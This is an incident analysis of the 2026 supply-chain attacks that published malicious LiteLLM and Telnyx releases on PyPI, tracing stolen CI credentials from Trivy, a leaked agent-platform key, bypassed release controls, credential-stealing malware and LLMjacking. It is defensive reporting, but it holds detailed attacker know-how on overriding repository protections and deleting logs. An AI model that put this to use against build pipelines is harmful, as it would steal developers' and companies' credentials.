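On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, believes the attacker stole its publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner it ran in CI. Investigators attribute the attack to TeamPCP, a group that steals credentials and extorts companies. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes a campaign that moved from project to project for more than a week, in which each theft gave the attackers access they used in later ones.

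The table lists the malicious releases related to the attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx, a communications library that the same group attacked three days later. Times are in UTC. The Trivy figures come from the maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), and the last two exposure windows come from PyPI.

| Malicious release | Available from | Exposure window |
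|---|---|---|
| Tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy in a workflow | 19 March, 17:43 | About 12 h |
| Tags of setup-trivy, which installs Trivy | 19 March, 17:43 | About 4 h |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | About 3 h |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 (Docker images only) | 22 March, 15:43 | About 10 h |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | 27 March | 3 h 42 min |

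### How Trivy's maintainers lost control twice

Trivy checks software for known vulnerabilities and other security problems. Its owner, Aqua Security, traces the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow and stole a privileged access token. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), this gave them a foothold in the systems that automate Trivy's releases.

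Trivy's maintainers disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing their credentials. The work took a few days, and they did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The advisory says the attacker could have used an old credential that still worked to read the new secrets, though it does not establish that this happened. Aqua Security did conclude that some credentials the attacker held were still valid after the replacement.

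On 19 March the attacker used an automated Trivy account to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. At about the same time, they redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, and all seven of setup-trivy, to malicious code. Aqua Security removed the malicious files and published safe versions the next day. On 22 March the attacker published two more malicious versions as Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. They also made some of Aqua Security's internal repositories public.

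### Why movable tags matter

Anyone with enough access to a GitHub repository can normally point an existing version tag, such as 0.34.2, at different code. A workflow that named trivy-action 0.34.2 therefore ran the real action on the morning of 19 March and the malicious one that evening, although nobody had edited the workflow.

This makes tags especially useful to an attacker. A poisoned release on PyPI reaches users who accept new versions, while redirected tags also reach cautious users who stayed on an old version. Here the malicious action stole secrets before running the usual scan, so the workflow appeared to finish normally.

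Workflows that pinned trivy-action to an exact commit were safe unless that commit predated a change made in April 2025. Before the change, trivy-action referred to setup-trivy by a tag, so even a clean copy of trivy-action fetched the malicious setup-trivy.

The attacker left only one tag, 0.35.0, unchanged. The advisory credits GitHub's immutable releases, a setting that prevents changes to a release after publication. Trivy's maintainers had turned it on two weeks earlier, before publishing 0.35.0. Aqua Security gives the same reason, but also suggests that the attacker may have left the tag alone because it already pointed to the code the malicious versions were based on, and because changing the latest release might have drawn attention. Either explanation could be true, so this tag is weak evidence of how well the setting works.

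GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the redirected tags. Aqua Security suspects that the attacker turned on this protection after redirecting the tags, which would have locked the malicious code in place. The badge shows that a tag can no longer be changed, but not that it still points to the original code. Because of the lock, the maintainers could not reuse the tags' names after deleting them, so they restored most of the old versions under names starting with "v". Users of those versions had to edit their workflows.

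### From the scanner to LiteLLM's publishing credentials

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives three reasons why a compromised scanner could lead to a malicious release. All of LiteLLM's CI steps ran in one shared environment on CircleCI. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing on PyPI and elsewhere. The scanning step installed Trivy without pinning its version. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a malicious copy of Trivy ran during a scan and read the credentials.

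Any one of three changes would have blocked that route. Pinning the version of Trivy would have kept out the malicious one. Running Trivy in a separate environment would have kept it from accessing the publishing credentials, which a scanner doesn't need. Trusted publishing would have left no PyPI token to steal.

The scanner could reach far more than the publishing credentials. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* counted more than 230 secrets in the scanning job, including GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, database addresses and keys for the model providers that LiteLLM supports. A gateway's developers need accounts with many providers to test it, so their build system can accumulate as many keys as a customer's proxy.

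Boost Security's investigation also raises doubts about how the malicious scanner reached LiteLLM. CircleCI's logs showed that the scanning job installed the clean version, 0.69.3, in every run the firm sampled between 19 and 24 March, and LiteLLM's GitHub workflows did not use trivy-action. Boost Security therefore thinks it more likely that a developer or another CI job downloaded the malicious scanner directly from GitHub or as a Docker image.

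Boost Security's sample does not rule out the scanning job, however. The job installed Trivy from a Linux package repository, and the Trivy advisory lists Linux packages among the ways 0.69.4 reached users. Those packages were available for about three hours on the evening of 19 March, so a single run in those hours, outside the sample, would have been enough for the theft. BerriAI hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to help confirm the source. The timing and the conclusions of both BerriAI and PyPI strongly support the link to Trivy, but these accounts do not identify the machine on which the theft took place.

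If the theft happened on 19 March, the attacker waited five days to use the PyPI token. A token issued through trusted publishing would have expired after 15 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, an AI company that used LiteLLM, argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack. It would certainly have prevented the attack as it happened. But according to Boost Security, the attacker also gained control of Dholakia's GitHub account and could use it to change LiteLLM's repositories. With that access, the attacker might have been able to publish through the project's own workflow, unless a second person had to approve the release.

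### What the malware sought and when it ran

The attacker uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Neither had a matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, and BerriAI found no malicious code in the repository's main branch.

Both versions looked for environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They encrypted what they found and sent it to the attacker. The malware also tried to install a program that would remain after the user removed LiteLLM. If it found suitable credentials for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, it tried to spread to those servers.

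In version 1.82.7, the malware ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy code, so a developer who used LiteLLM purely as a library was probably safe. Version 1.82.8 added a configuration file that Python reads at startup, so the malware ran whenever any Python program started in the environment where LiteLLM was installed, whether or not the program used LiteLLM.

PyPI and FutureSearch say that the malware ran on installation, while Boost Security says more cautiously that it ran in every Python process started afterwards. The difference didn't matter in practice for most users, because a machine that installs a Python package usually starts Python again soon. But it matters when counting victims, because a mirror or an archive can download a package without ever running Python in the affected environment.

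Many of the proxies that hold whole companies' provider keys were unaffected. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the official Docker image for the proxy was safe because it used pinned dependencies and did not install the malicious PyPI packages. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were also safe. The risk was to people who installed LiteLLM from PyPI that day without a version pin that excluded the malicious releases, including those who built their own Docker images or installed LiteLLM as a dependency of another package.

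### A bug in the malware exposed it

An engineer at FutureSearch was among those who installed LiteLLM as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reconstructs the discovery from the engineer's conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At 10:58, six minutes after the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.8, a plugin in the engineer's code editor restarted and reinstalled its dependencies, a set of 77 packages that included LiteLLM.

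The engineer's own project used a much older version, 1.70.4, and had an upper version limit that excluded the malicious releases. But the plugin had its own environment and no such limit. A developer can therefore pin a package correctly in an application and still receive a malicious release of it through a tool on the same computer.

The malware ran every time Python started, and it started a second Python process to do its work. That process launched the malware again, which started another process, and so on. Some 11,000 processes overwhelmed the laptop, and the engineer forced it to shut down at 11:09. The shutdown interrupted the malware as it was installing its permanent component, leaving only an empty file. It was unclear whether the malware had already sent out the engineer's credentials.

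Claude Code at first described the processes as harmless, probably the result of one of its own sessions getting stuck in a loop. The engineer asked it to keep looking, and at 11:40 it found the malicious file in LiteLLM. At 11:58 the engineer downloaded a fresh copy into an isolated environment, confirmed that PyPI was still offering the malicious version, and emailed PyPI's security team. A public warning followed four minutes later.

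FutureSearch notes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* that the runaway processes were a mistake by the attacker. Malware that collected the same files quietly would probably have gone unnoticed for longer. Luck played a large part in the early discovery, so this exposure window is a poor guide to how long a more careful attacker would have had.

The attacker also tried to suppress the warnings. At 11:48 another user had reported the malware to LiteLLM on GitHub. An hour later, according to Boost Security, the attacker used Dholakia's account to close that report. Automated accounts then buried it under messages such as "Thanks, that helped!", which made up 293 of its 334 comments. More than 40 per cent of these accounts were at least six years old, and many had real projects and professional profiles. Boost Security concludes that the attacker was probably using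 accounts stolen from real developers.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined LiteLLM 1 hour and 12 minutes after that. The malicious versions were available for about 2 hours and 32 minutes. If the upload was at 10:39, the first report came at 11:58, exactly when FutureSearch's engineer emailed PyPI, and the quarantine came at about 13:11. PyPI received 13 reports through its malware-reporting button.

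BerriAI gives a much shorter exposure window of about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch puts the quarantine at 11:25, 46 minutes after the first upload. Both figures are too short, because FutureSearch's own engineer could still download 1.82.8 at 11:58. According to Boost Security, the malicious version was also still available when the attacker closed the GitHub report at 12:49.

The difference matters to anyone checking whether they installed a malicious version. LiteLLM advised users to check everything they had installed between 10:39 and 16:00. But the user-contributed scripts it published for checking CI records searched by default only for jobs that started before 12:44. If PyPI's timing is right, a company that left this setting unchanged would have missed nearly half an hour of possible infections.

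### What the download counts imply

PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs are unpinned compares the download rate of the two malicious versions with LiteLLM's normal rate of 15 to 20 million installs a week:

- Malicious versions: 119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute
- All versions in a normal week: 15 to 20 million ÷ 10,080 minutes ≈ 1,490 to 1,980 a minute
- Unpinned share: 780 ÷ 1,980 ≈ 39 per cent, and 780 ÷ 1,490 ≈ 52 per cent

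PyPI uses a normal rate of about 1,700 a minute, near the middle of the range, which gives 46 per cent. The reasoning is that an installation accepting the newest version would have picked up a malicious one, while a pinned installation would have kept using an older one.

FutureSearch counted only 46,996 downloads in PyPI's public records. The two counts are compatible if FutureSearch covered only the first 46 minutes of a longer attack. Downloads would then have averaged about 1,020 a minute until 11:25 and about 680 a minute from then until the quarantine. If all 119,000 downloads had happened within 46 minutes, the rate would have been nearly 2,600 a minute, well above LiteLLM's normal rate across all versions. The larger count therefore also supports the longer window.

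PyPI's estimate is sensitive to the time window used. The same method gives an unpinned share of 52 to 69 per cent when applied to FutureSearch's 46 minutes. The method also uses a weekly average as the normal download rate. The attack took place on a Tuesday, when build systems are probably busier than average, and a higher normal rate would mean a lower unpinned share. Dividing the malicious downloads by all LiteLLM downloads in the same minutes would remove the need for an average, but neither source publishes that total.

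FutureSearch's figures also show that an attacker needs little time. Version 1.82.7 was the newest for only 13 minutes, yet it had 14,532 downloads in the period FutureSearch studied. Version 1.82.8 had 32,464 downloads, including 23,142 through pip and 8,901 through uv, a newer installer. Safe versions were more often downloaded with uv, which FutureSearch attributes to lock files.

Neither count measures the number of victims. CI systems and security firms examining suspicious releases inflate download counts, while internal mirrors lower them. Nearly a third of the downloads FutureSearch counted were also of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only if a program loaded the proxy.

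### The packages that let the malicious versions in

FutureSearch also found 2,337 other packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a dependency (*Have you been pwned?*, 2026). It checked the requirements in each package's latest version at the time of the attack, before maintainers began to exclude the malicious releases, and found that 2,054 packages, or 88 per cent, would have accepted a malicious version.

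| What the package required | Packages | Could install 1.82.7 or 1.82.8? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version of LiteLLM | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range with an upper limit above 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
| A range with an upper limit below 1.82.7 | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

Upper version limits helped in only 74 of the 457 packages that had them. Developers normally set these limits to avoid future versions that might break their code, for example by accepting everything below 2.0. An attacker can get past such a limit by giving the malicious release the next version number in the current series.

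It is also unreasonable to expect every library to name one exact version. If one library requires LiteLLM 1.80.0 and another requires 1.81.0, pip cannot install both libraries in the same environment. Library developers therefore usually accept a range of versions and let the application choose. FutureSearch points out that a lock file protects the library's own builds but has no effect on people who install the library.

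FutureSearch found that 88 per cent of packages could accept the malicious versions, while PyPI estimates that only about half of installs were unpinned. The figures can differ because an application's lock file can hold LiteLLM at a safe version even if every library in the application would accept a newer one. FutureSearch also counts packages rather than installs, so an abandoned package with no users counts as much as DSPy.

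The 2,337 packages are only the direct dependents, so the total number that could have passed on the malware is higher. FutureSearch did not calculate that total. The number of applications that use LiteLLM matters more for the damage, but it remains unknown.

### Telnyx, three days later

On 27 March the attacker published two malicious versions of Telnyx's Python library, which developers use to add calls and messages to their programs. According to Datadog, the malware ran as soon as a program imported the library. It collected credentials and encrypted them with the same public key as the LiteLLM malware, strong evidence that the same people were behind both.

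PyPI attributes both attacks to a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that has nothing to do with language models. If that is right, Telnyx was compromised through Trivy rather than through LiteLLM, which affects estimates of how far the damage spread through LLM packages. A dependency graph of either library would not include Trivy, because it ran on the build machines and was not part of the published packages.

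For Telnyx, the first report took 1 hour and 45 minutes, 26 minutes longer than for LiteLLM, and the quarantine took another 1 hour and 57 minutes. PyPI's system automatically quarantined the library after trusted reporters flagged it, but the malicious versions still stayed up over an hour longer than LiteLLM's. A less widely used library probably has fewer people to notice a problem quickly. It also has fewer users to infect in the meantime, but PyPI does not give a download count for Telnyx.

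### Exposure and confirmed harm

Installing a malicious version exposes an organisation to harm. Whether harm follows depends on what the malware finds, whether the data reaches the attacker and whether anyone uses it. Most of the large figures published since March describe exposure rather than actual harm.

In August 2026 the security firm CloudSEK estimated that the LiteLLM attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 CI pipelines. CloudSEK said these figures were reconstructed and needed independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). A personal blog post by paddo, *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (2026), puts the number of pipelines at about 434,000 and says that CloudSEK pieced the data together from stolen material the attackers had left in public. The headline of Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM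 Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) presents the exposure as fact, but its summary says only that the releases "may have exposed" credentials.

CloudSEK's figure of 434,000 pipelines is hard to reconcile with PyPI's data. It is more than three and a half times the number of malicious downloads, even though a single pipeline can easily download the package several times. Internal mirrors and caches could explain part of the gap. CloudSEK's data may also include pipelines that ran the malicious Trivy, or the figure may count individual records or runs instead of separate pipelines. Until someone with access to the data settles this, the figure can't be taken as the number of build systems that installed LiteLLM.

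The FBI's estimate is lower, even though it covers the whole TeamPCP campaign. The Record reports that an FBI official said the group's code had "potentially compromised more than a thousand organizations". That is consistent with 2,500, but it suggests that the investigators applied a stricter test or used different evidence. SecurityWeek reports that more than 500,000 corporate credentials were stolen in the campaign. One organisation can lose hundreds of credentials, as LiteLLM's own build system shows.

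SC Media lists Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Samsung and Salesforce as potentially affected. A company's name could appear in the stolen data because an employee installed LiteLLM, because a supplier held one of the company's keys, or because a file merely mentioned it. A company that is named has good reason to investigate and replace its credentials, but being named does not prove it was breached.

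The best-documented confirmed harm was to BerriAI. According to Boost Security's records, the attacker used Dholakia's account to make 70 private repositories public in just over three minutes. Some appeared to contain the production configurations of BerriAI's customers, and one contained a private key. The attacker also replaced the introductory pages of 182 of Dholakia's personal repositories with a taunt. This damage came from credentials stolen before the malicious releases, so it is not evidence of what happened to people who installed them.

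FutureSearch, which installed one of the two LiteLLM releases, reported minimal damage and no leak of user data. The Record names the European Commission and GitHub as downstream victims of the wider campaign but does not attribute either case to LiteLLM. The campaign clearly did serious damage, but it is much less certain how much of that damage came through the LiteLLM releases.

### The charges in Australia

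SOCRadar's *TeamPCP Arrests* (2026) reports that Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026, after an investigation with the FBI that began in April. The men appeared in court in Perth the next day. At the press conference, recorded in the Australian Federal Police's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), a police commander said the alleged syndicate had put malicious code into open-source software and caused financial losses and disruption.

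SecurityWeek reports that the younger man, whom the FBI describes as the group's alleged leader, is charged with computer hacking and money laundering, and the other man with hacking. The article puts the losses attributed to the group at hundreds of millions of dollars across all its activities.

The charges do not establish who carried out each step of the LiteLLM attack. The evidence for TeamPCP's involvement is mainly technical. The malware in the Trivy attack contained the group's name. Aqua Security acknowledges that the name could have been planted to mislead investigators, but the malware's methods also resembled the group's earlier work. Krebs (2026) reports in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* that the group was recruiting others and that its worm's source code had appeared online in May, so later attacks that use the same code may be the work of other people.

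### LiteLLM's new release pipeline

BerriAI stopped all releases after the attack. It replaced its publishing credentials and those of its maintainers, deleted about 6,000 old branches from the repository, and began pinning the tools it used in CI. It also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases, from 1.81.3 to 1.82.6, with their source code. All 20 matched, and the security firm Veria Labs separately reviewed the last 20 versions. Users who needed a safe version could therefore go back to 1.82.6.

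Releases resumed on 30 March with version 1.83.0, which came from a new pipeline that BerriAI calls "CI/CD v2". Dholakia and Jaff's plan split the old shared environment into separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. A compromised scanner should then expose only the secrets that scanning requires. BerriAI also planned to wait before adopting new versions of the tools it uses, and added zizmor, which checks GitHub workflows for insecure settings.

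BerriAI moved to trusted publishing for PyPI and began signing its Docker images. The signatures let users check that an image came from BerriAI even if someone steals the password for the service that distributes it. However, BerriAI signs every image with the same key, which has to stay secret for years, unlike the temporary keys behind PyPI's attestations. Anyone who stole BerriAI's key could sign malicious images that would pass the check.

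These changes address all three weaknesses that Dholakia and Jaff identified. They offer less protection against someone who controls the project's GitHub repositories, as the attacker did for part of 24 March, because the publishing workflow's instructions are stored there. In October 2026 an attacker again gained that control, using a key that BerriAI had accidentally published in May and never revoked, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

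## LiteLLM, October 2026: a malicious release through the official pipeline

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The attacker had gained control of BerriAI's GitHub organisation, the shared account that holds the company's repositories. This gave them control of the pipeline, which BerriAI had built to prevent a repeat of the March attack, so they did not need a PyPI token this time.

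The main account is *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by two BerriAI employees, Jensen and Wang (2026). It appeared on 23 October and replaced the status updates BerriAI had posted during its investigation, some of which were wrong. A Korean summary of the first updates, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), contains the original theory that the attacker found developers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. Articles from the first two days can therefore be wrong about how the attack began.

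### A leaked key that stayed valid

The attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when a commit to the public repository lite-harness included a configuration file. The file contained the master key to BerriAI's installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. BerriAI noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but it never revoked the master key.

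Overwriting a commit does not reliably delete it. GitHub can still show the old version to anyone who has its identifier, and anyone who copied the repository before the overwrite still has the file. Revoking a key makes every copy of it useless.

The master key remained valid for 136 days before the attacker used it on 10 October. They may have found it in May or only shortly before the attack.

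### An agent's token with an owner's powers

BerriAI had set up the platform as an experiment in which AI coding agents proposed changes to its software by opening pull requests on GitHub. For this, the platform needed a GitHub token that could only read certain repositories, upload a branch and open a pull request. But BerriAI gave it an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. Anyone who took the token from the platform had the owner's powers over every repository.

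The token came from GitHub's command-line program, which issues one after a user logs in with a second factor. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before changing sensitive settings, but Jensen and Wang explain that these tokens are exempt. Two-factor login therefore gave no protection once the attacker had the token.

BerriAI could have used a service account, an account for a program rather than a person, and limited it to the repositories the agents worked on. A thief could then have opened unwanted pull requests but not changed the release settings.

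Okta's *LiteLLM supply chain attack*, an explainer about the March incident, says broad tokens are common in agent software. It describes developers storing unchanging tokens in configuration files and using them to connect agents directly to production systems. Anyone who has such a token can use it from any computer. Okta sells identity software and benefits from this diagnosis, but the October theft fits it closely. Developers are also tempted to use broad tokens because they can't always list in advance what an agent will need to do.

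Within hours, the attacker used the owner's token to collect more tokens. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker added temporary branches to two of BerriAI's repositories at 22:11 UTC on 10 October. Workflows in those branches sent out secrets available to CI, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later.

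*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran* (Zanki, 2026) reports that the security firm Socket also traced such workflows to 11 days before the release, which supports BerriAI's date.

After the March attack, LiteLLM listed having fewer sensitive environment variables as a principle of its new pipeline. Trusted publishing removed the stored PyPI token, but in October CI workflows could still read two engineers' GitHub tokens, which were enough to start and approve a release.

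The attacker also took tokens for several other internal systems. There they looked mainly for keys to model providers.

### How the attacker produced the release

BerriAI keeps LiteLLM's release workflow in a separate repository. The workflow fetches LiteLLM's source code, builds the package and publishes it. The attacker prepared a malicious copy of the source under the name "Berri-AI", which differs from "BerriAI" only by a hyphen, and set out to make the workflow fetch that copy.

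The attacker first tried to get the change accepted through normal review, because with several employees' tokens they could make both the proposal and its approval look routine. But BerriAI had tightly restricted who could approve changes to the release repository, so the attacker couldn't get approval. They then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change directly, which left more evidence in GitHub's logs.

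The release also needed approval. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in BerriAI's office approves it. Earlier that week, BerriAI had relaxed this rule to publish more often and copy bug fixes to older versions, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

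The times below are from The Hacker News and from Jensen and Wang.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the release repository's protections and changes the source it uses |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes container images |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs |
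| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | BerriAI learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | BerriAI finishes removing the malicious images |

### Which controls held

BerriAI had several safeguards between a stolen GitHub token and a published package, most of them added after March.

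| Control | Purpose | Result in October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate release repository | Keep publishing apart from everyday code changes | Bypassed: the owner's token gave access to this repository too |
| Restricted approval of changes to that repository | Stop most staff accounts from altering the release process | Held at first, until the attacker overrode it with the owner's token |
| Approval of each release from a device in the office | Stop a remote attacker from publishing | Relaxed: BerriAI had suspended the requirement that week |
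| Approval by a second engineer, the temporary substitute | Stop one person from publishing alone | Bypassed with two stolen tokens |
| Trusted publishing | Leave no stored PyPI token to steal | Held for that purpose, but PyPI accepted the upload because it came from the registered workflow |
| Image signing | Let users check that an image came from BerriAI | Worked as designed, and so gave the malicious images valid signatures |

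In an early update, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls". The controls were separate, but they all depended on the organisation's owner, who could change the release repository, its approval rules and its workflow. The attacker could have switched off another rule of the same kind too.

Jensen and Wang make this point about the office device, arguing that the attacker could have removed that requirement with the owner's token and probably used the two engineers' tokens to attract less attention. If they are right, the attack was possible without relaxing the rule, though relaxing it made the attack less noticeable. Keeping the rule would have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change. That might not have helped much, since the attacker spent an hour overriding protections that morning and BerriAI learned of the attack only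 after the release was public.

An approval step outside GitHub would have been harder to override. npm offers one through staged publishing, but PyPI projects can only require approval through GitHub's settings, which an organisation's owner can change.

### Shorter exposure on PyPI, but malicious images too

The malicious package was on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 32 minutes in March. Machluf reported it 26 minutes after publication, whereas the first report in March took 79 minutes. Most of the exposure came after Machluf's report. BerriAI learned of the release almost an hour after that report, and the package was quarantined within about another half hour.

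The container images were available for 2 hours and 34 minutes. BerriAI took longer to remove them because it was early morning in California and the company had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry.

The official images were safe in March, but this time the pipeline built malicious ones, which appeared under the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" as well as the version number. A server that fetches "main-stable" each time it starts could therefore have picked up the malware during an ordinary restart. These images matter more than most installations of the package because companies use them to run the proxy, which holds the provider keys. Customers with LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected.

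Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, according to Martin. That is some 480 a minute, compared with about 780 in March, although LiteLLM had grown in the meantime. PyPI's method for estimating unpinned installs in March can be applied here:

- Malicious version: 49,000 downloads ÷ 103 minutes ≈ 480 a minute
- All versions, from pepy.tech's November figure: 97.0 million ÷ 43,200 minutes ≈ 2,250 a minute
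- Unpinned share: 480 ÷ 2,250 ≈ 21 per cent

The result for March was 46 per cent. Using March's normal download rate for October would give 28 per cent, still well below March's result. Both attacks took place on a weekday at nearly the same time of day, so the difference may mean that more developers had begun to pin LiteLLM or delay new releases. The comparison suggests an improvement but doesn't prove it, because Wiz, PyPI and pepy.tech may count downloads differently.

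Martin also writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but download counts don't measure the number of users.

### What the malware did

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), an analysis for the security firm SafeDep, reports that all seven of the release's ready-built files, for Linux, macOS and Windows, contained the same malware. It ran whenever any Python program started, as the malware in version 1.82.8 had in March.

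The malicious code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, CI secrets, browser passwords and tokens for AI tools. It also looked for the provider keys in a LiteLLM proxy's database, so the attacker had adapted it to a gateway. It then encrypted the data and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's.

A backdoor repeated the theft every hour and could download and run new code. An organisation that replaced its keys before removing the backdoor could therefore have had the new keys stolen within an hour.

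The Korean summary tells affected users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling version 1.106.2 with pip. The order also matters because pip is itself a Python program, and starting it with those files still in place would run the malware again, a danger the summary doesn't spell out.

### LLMjacking

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. The thief first tests which models an account can use, then sends requests to them.

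The attacker appears to have begun using stolen credentials soon after the October release. Martin reports that Wiz found the attacker testing credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS) within about four and a half hours of the upload, to see which AI models the accounts could access. This was at about 16:10 UTC, less than three hours after PyPI quarantined the package. A company that replaced its keys the next day would have been too late to prevent these tests.

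The finding is stronger evidence of harm than a download count, because it shows the attacker using credentials from the attack. It doesn't show how many accounts were involved or how much anyone had to pay. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Gateways are attractive targets for LLMjacking because each can hold keys for many providers. LiteLLM's spending limits on its virtual keys do not help if a thief steals a provider key, because the thief can send requests directly to the provider. A spending limit set at the provider would still apply.

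Thieves can also reach gateways without poisoning a package. In September 2026, Cohen and Shriki scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM installations on the public internet for Wiz (*Off Guard*, 2026). Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login, so strangers could have used almost 300 gateways. Cohen and Shriki also examined LiteLLM's code with Claude Code and found two serious flaws. One let anyone with an arbitrary token open a session with the part of the proxy that connects models to tools. Wiz confirmed this flaw on hundreds of public installations. The other let a logged-in user run code with full control of the server.

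Pinning LiteLLM to a safe version would not protect a gateway with a default master key. Any estimate of LLMjacking losses among LiteLLM users must therefore separate losses caused by the October release from those caused by badly configured servers and ordinary vulnerabilities.

### What the signature meant

BerriAI had begun signing its images after March to defend against stolen publishing credentials. According to Dholakia and Jaffer, it also wanted to prevent anyone from silently altering a release after publication. Signing helps because changing a signed image invalidates its signature.

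In October the attacker made the changes before signing, and the pipeline signed the release as usual. A user who ran the recommended check would have found a valid signature, which correctly showed that BerriAI's pipeline had published the file but could not show whether BerriAI's staff had meant to publish it.

Comparing the release with the public source code would have revealed more. Singh found that LiteLLM's public tag for 1.107.0 pointed to code whose version number was 1.108.0. The source archive on PyPI matched a later commit, apart from five edited files. The edits to four of them also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth had one added line that made the build tool include a folder missing from both the archive and the public repository. The ready-built packages contained the malware from that folder.

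Someone comparing the files would have had to recognise one suspicious line among several routine differences. Harmless mismatches like these, which Solarin and colleagues found across PyPI and npm, make malicious changes harder to spot. If LiteLLM's releases normally matched their source exactly, an automated check could have flagged the malicious one without anyone having to judge which differences were normal.

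A fuller build record might also have helped, since anyone checking a list of every repository the workflow fetched could have noticed the extra hyphen in "Berri-AI". After March, LiteLLM had announced plans to add build provenance to its pipeline.

### What BerriAI changed

BerriAI began by locking its public registries so that nobody could publish more images. Once it suspected its GitHub accounts were compromised, it removed every member from the organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not touched. It then assumed the attacker had every credential in the company and began revoking all of them, including those for outside suppliers, a far broader response than the single revocation it had missed in May.

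LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. On 15 November it switched from a stored key to temporary ones, like those used for PyPI's attestations (LiteLLM). As a result, there is no longer a permanent signing key to steal, and users no longer have to fetch the matching public key from LiteLLM's own repository, where an intruder might replace it.

The new signatures would probably not have exposed the October attack. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a version released on 4 December, in which users check that the signature came from the release workflow on the main branch of BerriAI's release repository. The attacker had controlled that repository, and if they ran the same workflow from the same branch, the malicious images would have passed this check.

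BerriAI also changed how it distributes fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities. On 27 October LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry, which opened on 12 November. Organisations with access will receive these fixes before BerriAI publishes them. BerriAI argues that attackers with AI agents can work out how to exploit a flaw as soon as they see the fix, before most users have upgraded. But until the fix is published, everyone else remains vulnerable without knowing it, and an organisation with early access may leak the details. The registry is meant for vulnerabilities and would not by itself prevent a poisoned release.

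On 30 October, the post *What we are changing after October 21* addressed why the improvements made after March had not prevented the second attack. On 2 November, BerriAI announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, according to the list of posts on LiteLLM's blog. Such a version normally receives fixes without new features, so its users have fewer releases to assess. BerriAI had relaxed its approval rule in October under pressure to publish faster, and it was still publishing releases at a high rate in November.

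On 23 November BerriAI reported that Trail of Bits had helped it harden LiteLLM and that further fixes were on the way.

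## Self-spreading malware on npm and PyPI, 2025 and 2026

In the chain of attacks from Trivy to LiteLLM, the attackers used credentials stolen from one project to break into the next. A worm is malware that does this automatically. Since September 2025, worms have infected hundreds of npm packages at a time, and some have reached PyPI and packages made for LLM applications.

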